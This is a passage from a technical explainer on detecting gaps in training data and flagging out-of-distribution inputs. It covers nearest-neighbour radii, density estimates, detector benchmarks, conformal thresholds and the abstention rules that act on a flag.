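With one variable, we can find the gaps by sorting the values and measuring the spaces between neighbours. In a plane, we can use a *Delaunay triangulation*, which joins the points into triangles so that the circle through each triangle's corners has no point inside. Each circle is therefore an empty ball, and a large one marks a gap. In $d$ dimensions, the triangles become shapes with $d + 1$ corners, and the circles become balls. To find the shifted ball for an input inside the hull, we also have to consider balls that pass through the input. We get these by adding the input to the triangulation.

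*The Largest Empty Sphere Problem in 3D Hollowed Point Clouds* (Moriya, 2024) uses such a triangulation to find cavities in three-dimensional shapes. A simpler method computes the empty-ball radius at every point of a regular grid and keeps the largest. With ten grid values per dimension, this requires 1,000 searches in three dimensions but 10 billion in ten dimensions.

Triangulation also becomes infeasible as the dimension $d$ grows. In the worst case, its running time for $n$ points grows as $n^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$, where the exponent is half the dimension, rounded up. For 1,000 points, this factor is a million in three dimensions and a trillion in seven. Zhang, Estro and colleagues (2025) found in *Into the Void* that triangulation was impractical above seven dimensions even with 1,000 points.

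Lemley, Jagodzinski and Andonie (2017), in *Big Holes in Big Data*, look for empty boxes instead of balls. A box is easy to describe as a rule, such as "no patients aged 10 to 80 with an income above $50,000". Finding the largest box exactly is also infeasible in high dimensions, so their program places a small empty box around a random point and expands it until training examples or the limits of the data block every side. It repeats this many times and keeps the largest boxes it finds, which may not include the largest one that exists. The work per box grows only with the square of the number of dimensions and of examples, and Lemley and colleagues applied the method to protein data with 39 dimensions.

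### Searching for gaps with moving points

Zhang and colleagues use points, called agents, that move through the space towards gaps. They borrow the rule of motion from the forces between molecules:

1. Place an agent at a random position and find its nearest training examples (nine in their main tests).
2. Compute a force from each neighbour. With $r$ for the distance to the neighbour and σ for a length scale (they use the average distance to the neighbours), it is proportional to $2(\sigma/r)^{13} - (\sigma/r)^7$. A positive value pushes the agent away from the neighbour and a negative value pulls it closer.
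3. Add the forces and move the agent a small step in the resulting direction.
4. Repeat until the total force almost vanishes or the agent has taken a set number of steps, 400 in their tests.

The repulsion keeps agents away from known examples, and the attraction stops them from drifting too far from the data. The paper defines the directions as pointing from the agent to its neighbours, which would reverse both effects, so an implementation needs the opposite directions. With 1,500 agents, the method needs at most 600,000 neighbour searches, which can run in parallel. The method doesn't guarantee finding the largest gap.

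Zhang and colleagues wanted to find better designs for computer storage systems. Their program proposes designs that fall in gaps in the training data, measures how some of them perform, adds the results to the data and retrains a neural network that predicts performance. An engineer could use the same loop to collect data wherever a model lacks it.

Each search's score measures how good a range of trade-offs it found between speed and cost, and higher is better. A random walk takes as many steps as an agent but in a random direction.

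| Known designs at the start | Gap search | Random sampling | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.319 | 0.295 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 0.450 | 0.409 | 0.413 |
| 3,000, with further optimisation | 0.453 | 0.418 | 0.422 |

The gap search was significantly better in the last two tests, but in those tests the same neural network both selected and scored the designs. The network's average error was 7.9%, so the advantage may be partly due to its errors. In the first test, a simulator of the storage system scored the designs, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.58). Ten graduate students who used the search with an interactive display scored 0.393, significantly better than either automatic method.

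Another experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, is closer to a flag's purpose of identifying unreliable predictions. They compressed each image of a handwritten digit to four numbers, searched for gaps in that space, and turned the points they found back into images. A classifier with 99.17% accuracy on ordinary digits misclassified many of these images. They don't report the share it got wrong, so we can't tell how much more often it failed in gaps than elsewhere.

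They also used the search to add more than 6,000 artificial wines to a data set of chemical measurements and quality ratings. The accuracy of a model that predicts quality rose from 60% to 80%. But they gave each artificial wine the rating of its nearest real neighbour, so the increase doesn't show how accurate the model would have been with real measurements from the gaps.

Lemley and colleagues distinguish gaps where too few examples are available from gaps where the combination of values is impossible. Collecting more records is unlikely to fill the second kind, such as a lack of 5-year-olds who weigh 150 kg. Zhang and colleagues' search treats the variables as independent, so it can return impossible combinations, and someone who knows the subject has to rule them out.

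## How the radius relates to density estimates and other novelty detectors

Training examples are scarce where inputs are rare, so a large empty-ball radius usually means that the source of the training data seldom produces such inputs. The radius therefore gives a rough estimate of *density*, the probability per unit of volume around the input. Other novelty detectors also measure how unusual an input is, but they use the training examples differently and give very different results for some inputs.

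### From the radius to a density estimate

Suppose a source with density $p$ produces $n$ training examples independently. Let $m$ be the probability that an example falls within distance $r$ of the input $x$.

1. One example misses the ball of radius $r$ with probability $1 - m$, so all $n$ miss it with probability $(1-m)^n$. This is the chance that the ball is empty.
2. If the ball is small enough for the density to be nearly constant inside it, $m$ is about $p(x)\,V_d\,r^d$, where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions.
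3. The ball that just reaches the k-th neighbour, at distance $r_k$, holds $k$ of the $n$ examples, so its $m$ should be about $k/n$. Setting the two expressions equal gives

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r_k^d}.$$

With $n$, $k$ and $d$ fixed, only $r_k$ varies between inputs, and the density estimate falls as $r_k$ grows. An input has $r_k > t$ exactly when its estimated density is below $k/(n V_d t^d)$, so a threshold on the distance flags the same inputs as the corresponding threshold on the density estimate.

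For the four patients aged 5, 10, 80 and 90, a ball of radius $r$ is an interval of length $2r$. With k = 1, the estimated density is 1/(4 × 4) = 0.0625 per year at age 8 and 1/(4 × 60) = 0.0042 per year at age 40.

These values are very noisy. By step 1, the ball reaching the nearest example has a 95% chance of holding a probability between about $0.025/n$ and $3.7/n$, a range of nearly 150 to 1. With k = 50, the range is about $37/n$ to $65/n$. A larger k therefore gives a better density estimate, but not necessarily a better warning of error. If the training set happens to include a rare kind of patient, the model has learned from that patient, and the small radius correctly reflects this even though the density is low.

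### How much data it takes to shrink the radius

The median radius at $x$ is the $r$ for which $(1-m)^n = 1/2$, or $m \approx 0.69/n$. Since $m$ is proportional to $r^d$, the median radius is proportional to $n^{-1/d}$, and halving it takes $2^d$ times the data.

| Dimensions | Data needed to halve the radius | Radius left after collecting ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 10% |
| 2 | 4 times | 32% |
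| 10 | 1,024 times | 79% |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ times | 98% |

Collecting more data from the same source therefore does little to tighten the error bound $L\rho$ in many dimensions. It also doesn't help in a true gap. If the hospital never treats anyone aged 10 to 80, the 40-year-old's radius will stay close to 30 however many records it adds.

### Why distances become similar in many dimensions

Suppose every coordinate of every point is an independent draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The squared difference between two points in one coordinate averages 2, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt 8$. Over $d$ coordinates, the squared distance averages $2d$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$, so its relative variation is $\sqrt{2/d}$, which shrinks as $d$ grows. This effect is called the *concentration* of distances.

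In 768 dimensions, two random points are about 39 apart, give or take 1. The nearest of 50,000 training examples to a typical new input is still about 36 away. In two dimensions, the average distance is about 1.8 and the nearest example is typically about 0.01 away.

Whether this makes the flag useless depends on how an unfamiliar input differs from familiar ones. A shift of one standard deviation in all 768 coordinates raises the input's typical distance to the training examples from 39 to 48, which is easy to detect. But a shift of five standard deviations in a single coordinate raises it by only about 0.3, less than the ordinary variation between familiar inputs. That shift would be obvious in a plot of the one coordinate, but the distance combines it with the variation in the other 767.

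Real feature vectors are usually more favourable than this, because their coordinates depend on each other. If the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $q$ (the *intrinsic dimension*), a small ball around a point on the surface holds a probability proportional to $r^q$, so halving the radius takes $2^q$ times as much data. Yang and colleagues' colon-tissue classifier had 2,048 features that varied in only about five directions. If the intrinsic dimension of these features is also five, halving the radius takes 32 times as much data.

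We can estimate $q$ from neighbour distances. Since $r_k$ grows as $k^{1/q}$, doubling $k$ multiplies it by $2^{1/q}$. If the 20th neighbour is on average 15% further away than the 10th, $q$ is $\log 2 / \log 1.15$, or about 5.

An input at height $h$ off the surface always has a radius of at least $h$, while more data reduce the radii of familiar inputs, so the input becomes easier to flag as data are added. But if the intrinsic dimension differs between regions, no single $d$ fits every input, and the ranking by radius may differ from the ranking by density.

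### Five detectors on the same patients

The table compares the radius with four alternatives, defined below. The local outlier factor uses k = 1. The Gaussian process has a length scale of 30 years and no noise, and the table gives its variance as a fraction of its variance without any data.

| New patient's age | Radius | Mahalanobis distance | Local outlier factor | Gaussian process variance | Training patients within 20 years |
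|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.16 | 6 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 50 | 30 | 0.10 | 3 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.38 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 120 | 30 | 1.89 | 3 | 0.37 | 0 |

The Mahalanobis distance, computed with a single mean for all the data, is a patient's distance from the mean age of 46.25 divided by the standard deviation of 39 years. By this measure, the 40-year-old and the 50-year-old look more typical than any of the training patients, who all have distances of at least 0.87. The same happens in two dimensions if the training examples form a ring. The mean is at the ring's empty centre, so the centre has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, even though the largest empty ball around it has the same radius as the ring.

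*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version for classifiers, which has one mean per class and a shared covariance, and measures the distance from an input to the nearest class mean. If the children and the elderly patients belong to different classes, their means are 7.5 and 85 and the shared standard deviation is about 4 years. The 40-year-old is about 8 standard deviations from the nearest mean, so the detector flags the 40-year-old. It still misses gaps inside a class, but it needs very little memory. For 1,000 classes and 768 features, the means and the covariance take about 1.4 million numbers, compared with nearly a billion for all of ImageNet's training vectors.

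**Local outlier factor (LOF).** This score compares an input's distance to its neighbours with the neighbours' own spacing. Let $a(x)$ be the average, over the k nearest training examples $o$, of the larger of two numbers: the distance from $x$ to $o$, and the k-th neighbour distance of $o$ itself. Then

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o} \frac{a(x)}{a(o)}.$$

A value near 1 means the input is about as isolated as its neighbours. The 40-year-old and the 50-year-old are both 30 years from the nearest patient, but the 40-year-old scores 6 and the 50-year-old scores 3. The two children are 5 years apart and the two elderly patients are 10 years apart, so a 30-year gap is smaller relative to the spacing of the elderly pair. The 100-year-old and the 8-year-old both score 1.

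Measuring distance relative to local spacing helps in sparse clusters, where even familiar inputs have large radii. But if the training set has many near-identical copies of one record, their spacing is almost zero, so an input that differs harmlessly from that record gets a very large score. The error bound depends on the absolute distance, so the radius is the better guide to the possible error if the true function changes equally fast everywhere.

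The radius gives an upper limit on a Gaussian process's variance, but the variance depends on the arrangement of all the training examples. The 40-year-old and the 120-year-old both have a radius of 30. The variance is lower for the 40-year-old (0.15) than for the 120-year-old (0.37) because the 40-year-old has training patients on both sides. The variance can therefore distinguish a gap in the data from the region beyond the edge of the data, which the radius can't.

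Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, turn the variance into a score between 0 and 1, which is the share of the original variance that the training data removed. The 40-year-old's score is 0.85 and the 120-year-old's is 0.63. The researchers tested an anomaly detector on simulated data, with 50 training points and 1,000 test points. When they withheld judgement wherever the score was low, the detector was considerably more accurate on the remaining points.

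The score is only as good as the assumed correlation between inputs. With the length scale of 30 years, the 100-year-old's variance is 2% of its original value, although we have no evidence that risk changes so smoothly after 90. An assumed correlation can also reflect how inputs are related more realistically than straight-line distance does. For household electricity use, Butler and colleagues chose a periodic correlation, so that a reading helps predict others at the same point in the cycle even when many readings lie between them.

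Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues (2022), in *NOMU*, train a neural network with a second output for uncertainty, which is close to a learned radius. They argue that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training inputs, including in the gaps between them, and that features which matter for the prediction should count more towards that distance. The loss penalises uncertainty at the training points and rewards it everywhere else, while a penalty on large weights keeps the output from changing abruptly. Engineers can add the uncertainty output to a finished model if they still have its training data.

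**Fixed-radius coverage.** *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes* (Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues, 2021) counts the training examples within a fixed distance $h$ of an input and calls the input covered if there are at least k. This is the same as checking whether the k-th nearest training example is within $h$. The count can't rank inputs that have no training examples within $h$, so the 40-year-old and the 120-year-old both get zero. In dense regions, it can distinguish an input with two neighbours from one with two hundred, even if their nearest neighbours are equally close.

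Asudeh and colleagues use the definition to map the uncovered region before anyone makes a prediction. With two variables, they divide the plane into cells whose points all have the same k nearest examples. The covered part of a cell is the set of points within $h$ of all k. Building the map takes time proportional to at most $k^2 n \log n$, and checking an input against it takes about $k + \log n$ steps. The exact method isn't practical with many variables, so they approximate the region by sampling random points. They also caution that a model can be good despite poor coverage, since missing data far from a classifier's decision boundary may not make it less accurate.

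An empty neighbourhood needs special treatment in the theory of nearest-neighbour prediction too. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) analyses a method that averages the outcomes of all training examples within a distance $h$ of the input, and returns zero by convention if there are none. If all outcomes are between 0.7 and 1.3, the error is at most 0.6 when the method finds a neighbour, but can reach 1.3 when it doesn't. A flag for uncovered inputs would let a system abstain instead of returning zero.

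### Why generative models can find unfamiliar images likely

The radius is a crude density estimate, but a better estimate does not necessarily make a better flag. *Deep generative models* learn the distribution of their training images, and many can compute the density they assign to a new image, called its *likelihood*. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) reported that models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

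One explanation is that an image can have a very high density even if the source almost never produces anything like it. Suppose a simple model predicts each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image from the one before, and its prediction errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$.

1. An error of $e$ lowers the logarithm of the likelihood by $e^2/2s^2$. In familiar pictures, $e^2$ averages $s^2$, so each number costs 1/2 on average.
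2. Over the whole picture, that comes to about 1,536.
3. In a uniform grey picture, each number equals the one before, so every error is zero and there is no cost. Its likelihood is $e^{1536}$ times that of a familiar picture.

Smooth, simple pictures benefit in the same way to a lesser degree, and house numbers tend to be smoother than photographs of animals.

The radius can fail in the same way. If we represent each picture by its 3,072 prediction errors, the uniform picture is at the origin, about $55s$ from every training picture, while the training pictures are about $78s$ from each other. The uniform picture is therefore closer to the training data than a typical familiar picture is. In many dimensions, the empty centre of a ring no longer has a large radius compared with points on the ring, unless the training set is enormous. Unfamiliar images tend to have shorter feature vectors,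 so this is another reason to scale the vectors to unit length.

One remedy is to flag likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. In the example, the log-likelihoods of familiar pictures are about 1,536 below the maximum and vary by only about 39, so an image at the maximum is extremely unusual. But this test misses unfamiliar images whose likelihood is ordinary.

Another explanation is that density depends on the choice of coordinates. If ages 10 and 80 have the same density per year, the density at age 80 is eight times that at age 10 per unit of log(age), because a unit of log(age) covers eight times as many years there. Even a perfect density model would rank inputs differently in the two coordinates. The radius also changes with the units and the feature space.

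*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) cites the high likelihoods that generative models give to simple unfamiliar images as a reason to consider these models less reliable than detectors built on classifiers. Engineers can also fit a generative model to a classifier's features instead of to raw images. In the only recent test of this among the benchmarks below, on models of materials, the approach did barely better than chance, as did every other detector tested.

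### No detector wins every recent benchmark

Yahiaoui and colleagues compare detectors on OpenOOD, a standard collection of tests for unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC for three classifiers trained on ImageNet, averaged over images that differ clearly from the training data (plants, textures, and varied web photographs). *ASH* edits the network's activations before computing the class scores. Yahiaoui and colleagues' own method, *bounding boxes*, records the range of each feature within clusters of training examples, then counts how many of the input's features fall outside these ranges.

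| Detector | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.852 | 0.860 | 0.863 |
| k-th neighbour distance | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.894 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.743 | 0.926 | 0.915 |
| ASH | 0.957 | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.951 | 0.920 | 0.930 |

ASH had the best score in this table on ResNet-50 but was no better than chance on the other two networks. The Mahalanobis distance was the worst on ResNet-50 and the best on ViT-B/16. The neighbour distance was never the best, but its score varied little between the networks. It beat softmax confidence on all three networks, but not on harder images that resemble the training classes, where its AUROC on ResNet-50 was 0.711, compared with 0.760 for confidence.

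Hassan and colleagues suggest that the choice of features matters at least as much as the choice of detector. An image classifier usually computes each feature by averaging a map of responses across the picture, which discards information about how much the responses vary. They add a multiple of the standard deviation to each average before measuring distances. On a Swin-B network trained on ImageNet, this reduced the neighbour distance's average FPR95 over five collections from 69.1% to 37.2%. The ranking of detectors can also depend on the measure. The unmodified neighbour distance had a better AUROC than softmax confidence (0.870 against 0.818) but a worse FPR95 (69.1% against 61.3%).

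Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They searched ImageNet's own validation images for pictures whose true subject belongs to none of its 1,000 classes, and confirmed 655. One shows a Denison barb, a tropical fish, but is labelled "electric ray". They tested 21 detectors on each of eight classifiers. The neighbour distance missed between 75% and 92% of the images, depending on the classifier, and was never the best detector. The best detector for each classifier still missed between 64% and 80%. For six of the eight classifiers, the best was a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales features to unit length.

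Rozumnyi and colleagues also ran the 21 detectors on 14 other collections, some of which overlap, using one classifier, EVA02-L. Seven detectors had the lowest FPR95 on at least one collection. The unit-length Mahalanobis distance had the lowest on six of the 14, and the neighbour distance on none.

These results support using Mahalanobis variants to recognise new kinds of objects with modern image classifiers. The unfamiliar images come from other classes or other collections, so the results provide little evidence about gaps inside a class, where a single mean is most likely to fail.

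Outside image classification, even the best of these detectors can fail. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 detectors on neural networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness. They held out groups of materials, such as carbides or cubic crystals, and checked whether each detector could tell them from the training groups. The table gives the average AUROC over 264 combinations of property, network and held-out group. The *linear probe* is a classifier trained on examples from both groups, so it can't be used as a detector, but it indicates roughly how much information the features contain.

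| Detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Angle to the nearest training example | 0.531 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 |
| Generative model of the features | 0.520 |
| Mahalanobis variant | 0.513 |
| k-th neighbour distance, k = 20 | 0.512 |
| k-th neighbour distance, k = 50 | 0.508 |
| Linear probe | 0.543 |

On unit-length features, the angle to the nearest example ranks inputs in the same order as the empty-ball radius, so the best of the 15 detectors was equivalent to the radius. Its AUROC of 0.531 was barely better than chance. In most combinations even the probe was close to chance, which suggests that the features had lost the information that distinguished the held-out group. In a few combinations, the probe separated the groups almost perfectly but the detectors did not, possibly because the groups differed in only a few directions and noise in the others obscured the difference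 when distance was measured over all features.

In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's average error was no larger on the held-out groups than on familiar materials. In the rest, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the more the error increased. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the contrast with image benchmarks to the training task, since predicting a number doesn't push the features into separate classes. A detector's ranking on ImageNet therefore may not carry over to a regression model.

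## Setting the threshold and acting on a flag

To turn the radius into a flag, an engineer has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to inputs whose radius exceeds it. Engineers usually choose the threshold to limit how many familiar inputs the flag rejects by mistake. This requires only familiar examples, but it doesn't determine how many wrong predictions the flag will catch.

### Reading the threshold off a calibration set

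A *calibration set* is a collection of familiar examples that the engineer kept out of training. With $n$ of them, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute each calibration example's distance to the nearest training example.
2. Choose the share α of familiar inputs that the flag may reject, such as 5%.
3. Sort the $n$ radii from smallest to largest and take the one at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.
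4. Flag every new input with a radius above the threshold.

With 999 calibration examples and α = 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest radius.

The formula uses $n + 1$ to include the new input in the count, which matters in small sets. In the earlier AUROC example, the two largest of the 20 familiar radii were 4 and 12, so a threshold of 4 accepted 19 of the 20. But a new familiar input is equally likely to take any of 21 places in the ranking, and two of those places are above 4, so this threshold would flag 9.5% of new familiar inputs on average. The formula gives a threshold of 12, which would flag 4.8% on average but would miss two of the five out-of-distribution inputs instead of one.

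A target of 1% requires at least 99 calibration examples. With fewer, the position in step 3 is larger than $n$, and the guarantee does not hold for any threshold.

### When only training examples are available

If no validation set or record of past failures exists, Yousefzadeh suggests scoring the training examples and using, for instance, the 99th percentile as the threshold. But each training example is at distance zero from itself, so an ordinary search gives them all a radius of zero. The threshold is then zero, which flags every new input that isn't an exact copy of a training example.

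The remedy is to leave each example out of its own search. The four patients aged 5, 10, 80 and 90 then have radii of 5, 5, 10 and 10. With the k-th neighbour distance, skipping this step is the same as using k − 1 instead of k, which hardly matters at k = 50 but makes the threshold useless at k = 1. Several records of the same patient cause a similar problem, so the search should leave out all of that patient's records.

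Even then, the threshold may be too low if training has pulled the training examples closer together in feature space than new examples of the same kind are. The flag will then raise more false alarms than intended. In *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey of models that can abstain, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) recommend using held-out data to set the threshold, because scores on the training set may reflect overfitting.

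### A p-value for each input

A *conformal p-value* shows how unusual a radius is compared with the calibration set:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration radii at least as large as the new one}}{n + 1}.$$

If 12 of 999 calibration radii are at least as large as the new one, then p = 13/1000 = 0.013. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α gives the same decisions as the threshold above. The guarantee follows from a short argument about ranks:

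1. Suppose the new input and the calibration inputs are independent draws from the same source. Without ties, the new radius is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ places in the ranking.
2. The flag fires only if the new radius is among the largest $\alpha(n+1)$, rounded down.
3. The probability of this is at most α. Ties can only lower it.

The argument doesn't depend on the model or the shape of the distribution of radii, but it requires that the engineer didn't use the calibration set to choose k or the feature space.

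The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. With α = 5%, the long-run false-alarm rate for one particular set of 999 examples is usually between 3.7% and 6.4%. For a set of 99, it can easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%.

The chance that a flagged input is unfamiliar depends partly on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so a p-value of 0.013 doesn't mean that the input has a 1.3% chance of being familiar. Nor does it mean that the prediction has a 98.7% chance of being wrong. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the test flags all of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 500 familiar inputs, so only about 2% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

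The guarantee also doesn't limit how many errors the flag misses. A flag that ignores the input and fires at random 5% of the time has the same guarantee, but it catches only 5% of the errors.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the source changes. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They set a threshold on Sun and colleagues' neighbour distance, aiming to flag 1% of such images. The table gives the range over the four networks they examined in detail, with k = 1.

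| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy on accepted images | Accuracy on flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3–1.6% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real radar | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Photographs of other objects | 100% | – | – |

On noisy simulated images, the false-alarm rate was close to the target. Removing the noise made the flag reject about half of the images or more, although the networks classified at least 91% of them correctly. One network was more accurate on flagged images (92%) than on accepted ones (83%). On real radar images, the flag was more informative, because all four networks were less accurate on flagged images than on accepted ones.

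Rainey and colleagues conclude that the flag is a poor indicator of whether a model can still do its task. If engineers know that a model handles a new kind of image well, they can collect examples of that kind and recalibrate.

### False alarms can fall mostly on a small group

False-alarm rates can differ greatly between groups even when the overall rate is 5%. Suppose 900 training examples come from a large group and 100 from a small one, and new inputs arrive in the same proportions. The groups are far apart and equally spread out, so a ball of the threshold radius around a new input has the same probability $m$ of containing any given training example from the input's own group, whichever group that is.

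The flag fires if the ball is empty. For the small group, the probability of this is $q = (1-m)^{100}$. For the large group, it is $(1-m)^{900} = q^9$. An overall rate of 5% requires

$$0.1\,q + 0.9\,q^9 = 0.05,$$

which gives q ≈ 0.486. The flag therefore rejects 49% of the small group and 0.15% of the large one. The small group supplies a tenth of the inputs and receives 97% of the false alarms.

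The overall rate also depends on the mix of inputs. If the small group's share rises from 10% to 30% with the same training data and threshold, the overall rate rises from 5% to about 15%.

One remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group, which gives both a rate of 5% if each has enough calibration examples. But in two dimensions, the small group's threshold would be three times the other group's, so the error bound $L\rho$ for its accepted inputs would also be three times as large. Some of the original alarms may also have been justified, because the model had less data on the small group.

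Ruggieri and Pugnana warn that abstaining can widen differences in accuracy between groups even when it raises average accuracy. People whose cases the model abstains on may also have to wait longer for a decision, or never get one.

### Combining the radius with other distances

Yousefzadeh's *ambiguity score* combines the empty-ball radius ρ with three other distances in feature space. Let $h$ be the distance to the nearest *class hull* (the convex hull of one class's training examples), $b$ the distance to the nearest decision boundary, and $c$ the difference between the distances to the two nearest class hulls. The score is

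$$\zeta = \frac{(h + \varepsilon)(\rho + \varepsilon)}{b\,c},$$

where ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score above zero inside a hull. Yousefzadeh also raises the fraction to a fixed positive power to bring scores into a convenient range, which doesn't change their order.

The table shows the score applied to two sets of training patients. Set 1 is the earlier treatment example, with the decision boundary at age 25 between the children (treatment A) and the elderly patients (treatment B). In set 2, all four of those patients respond to A, two more patients aged 95 and 99 respond to B, and the boundary is at age 92.5.

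| Training set | New patient's age | $h$ | ρ | $b$ | $c$ | Score, ε = 0.01 | Score, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 6.00 | 6.04 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 75 | 80 | 0.0167 | 0.0170 |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 52.5 | 55 | 0.00010 | 0.00104 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 89.5 | 90 | 0.00050 | 0.00055 |

The score works well in set 1. The 40-year-old is far from the training data, fairly close to the boundary and almost midway between the classes, and scores about 360 times as high as the 100-year-old.

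The score has a weakness in set 2, where the 40-year-old is now in a gap inside the hull of treatment A. There $h$ is zero, so the score multiplies the radius by little more than ε. With ε = 0.01, the 3-year-old, who is two years from the nearest training patient, scores higher than the 40-year-old, who is 30 years from the nearest one. With ε = 0.1, the order reverses. The choice of ε can therefore affect the order of inputs, although Yousefzadeh claims that it never does.

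The hull distance $h$ and the radius ρ also overlap. The nearest training example belongs to one of the class hulls, so $h$ can never exceed ρ. The score therefore counts much of the same distance twice outside the hulls. Inside a hull, it nearly cancels the radius, which is meant to detect gaps there.

Yousefzadeh states that the score approaches ε² as the radius approaches zero, which would mark the input as unambiguous, but this omits the denominator. The limit is $\varepsilon^2/(bc)$. If $b$ and $c$ are both 0.001 and ε is 0.01, an exact copy of a training example scores 100. Any input inside two class hulls has $c = 0$ and an infinite score, however close it is to training examples.

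The threshold for the combined score will also be too low if each training example is scored against data that includes it. In set 1, with ε = 0.01, the highest score of any training patient is about 0.0000001. A new 8-year-old scores about 170 times as high, so even this ordinary patient would be above the threshold. To avoid this, the engineer has to leave each example out of both its class hull and its neighbour search when scoring it.

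Yousefzadeh's abstention rule compares the score with a threshold. If the score is higher, the model returns "unsure" and an explanation instead of a class. Otherwise, it returns the class and the score. The preferred threshold best separates right from wrong predictions on a validation set, or best identifies known failures.

The explanation is an automatically filled template that gives the predicted class, the two classes the input is close to, and the percentiles of the overall score, hull distance, boundary distance and radius. For the 40-year-old in set 2, it would show an unusually large radius even though the overall score is low.

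An engineer can keep this advantage by using separate flags for the radius and the boundary distance. If each rejects at most 2.5% of familiar inputs on average, together they reject at most 5%. Yousefzadeh also suggests training a small classifier on the four distances, which avoids a fixed formula but requires inputs on which the model fails.

### Making an error estimate more cautious

The neighbour distance can also adjust an estimate of the error itself. Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Locus*, compute an upper limit $U(x)$ on a prediction's *loss*, such as the number of dollars by which it misses a house's price. The method works with any finished model:

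1. Record the model's loss on every calibration example and split the examples into two halves.
2. On one half, fit a second model that predicts the loss from the input. This model produces many plausible distributions of the loss at each input.
3. For each possible loss level, every distribution gives a probability that the loss stays below it. Sort these probabilities and use one from position γ in the ranking, where 0 is the lowest and 1 the highest. A lower γ gives a more cautious limit.
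4. On the other half, adjust the limits with the rank argument so that a new loss stays within its limit with a probability of at least 90%.

The position γ depends on $r$, the distance to the 50th nearest example in the half used for step 2. Barreto and colleagues compare $r$ with its median and 90th percentile over that half:

$$s = \frac{r - r_{\text{median}}}{r_{90\%} - r_{\text{median}}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9 - \frac{0.75}{1 + e^{-s}}.$$

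A tiny constant added to the denominator of $s$ avoids division by zero. At a typical input, γ is 0.525, close to the middle of the plausible distributions. It falls to 0.35 at the 90th percentile and approaches 0.15 far from the data. Step 4 keeps the 90% guarantee whatever rule step 3 uses.

To turn the limit into a flag, the user chooses the largest tolerable loss, τ, and accepts a prediction if $U(x) \le \tau$. If an accepted prediction has a loss above τ, its loss is also above $U(x)$, and the loss exceeds $U(x)$ for at most 10% of inputs. So at most 10% of all inputs have an accepted prediction with a loss above τ. The share among accepted predictions can be higher. If the user accepts predictions for only 5% of inputs, the guarantee holds even if every one of them has a loss above τ.

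In one example, the model valued a house at $337,830, but it sold for $150,000. The estimated limit on the error was $188,920, just above the actual error of $187,830. The flag rejected the prediction because this limit exceeded the tolerance of $70,000. But the flag can also reject predictions whose errors are within the tolerance. When Barreto and colleagues set the tolerance so that about 30% of predictions had errors above it, the median acceptance rate was 0% on four of 13 data sets for every version of the method.

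They then relaxed the flag to accept about 70% of inputs and measured how many accepted predictions still exceeded the tolerance. The table compares one version of the loss model, both with and without the neighbour distance, to Isolation Forest, a novelty detector that uses only the inputs. If inputs were accepted at random, about 30% of the accepted predictions would exceed the tolerance.

| Data set | Isolation Forest | Loss limit without neighbour distance | Loss limit with neighbour distance |
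|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 34.8% | 18.8% | 19.3% |
| Airfoils | 31.0% | 24.7% | 23.1% |
| Concrete | 33.5% | 25.3% | 26.2% |
| Wave farms | 34.8% | 15.2% | 14.9% |

Estimating the loss helped far more than adding the neighbour distance. The version with the neighbour distance had a lower rate on eight of the 13 data sets, a higher rate on three and the same rate on two. The largest difference was 1.6 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. The test inputs came from the same source as the calibration set, so the experiment gives little evidence about large gaps, where extra caution should matter most.

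### What to do with a flagged input

Ruggieri and Pugnana call abstaining on inputs far from the training data *novelty rejection* and abstaining on inputs near a decision boundary *ambiguity rejection*. They cite a health-care system that uses the local outlier factor to withhold predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

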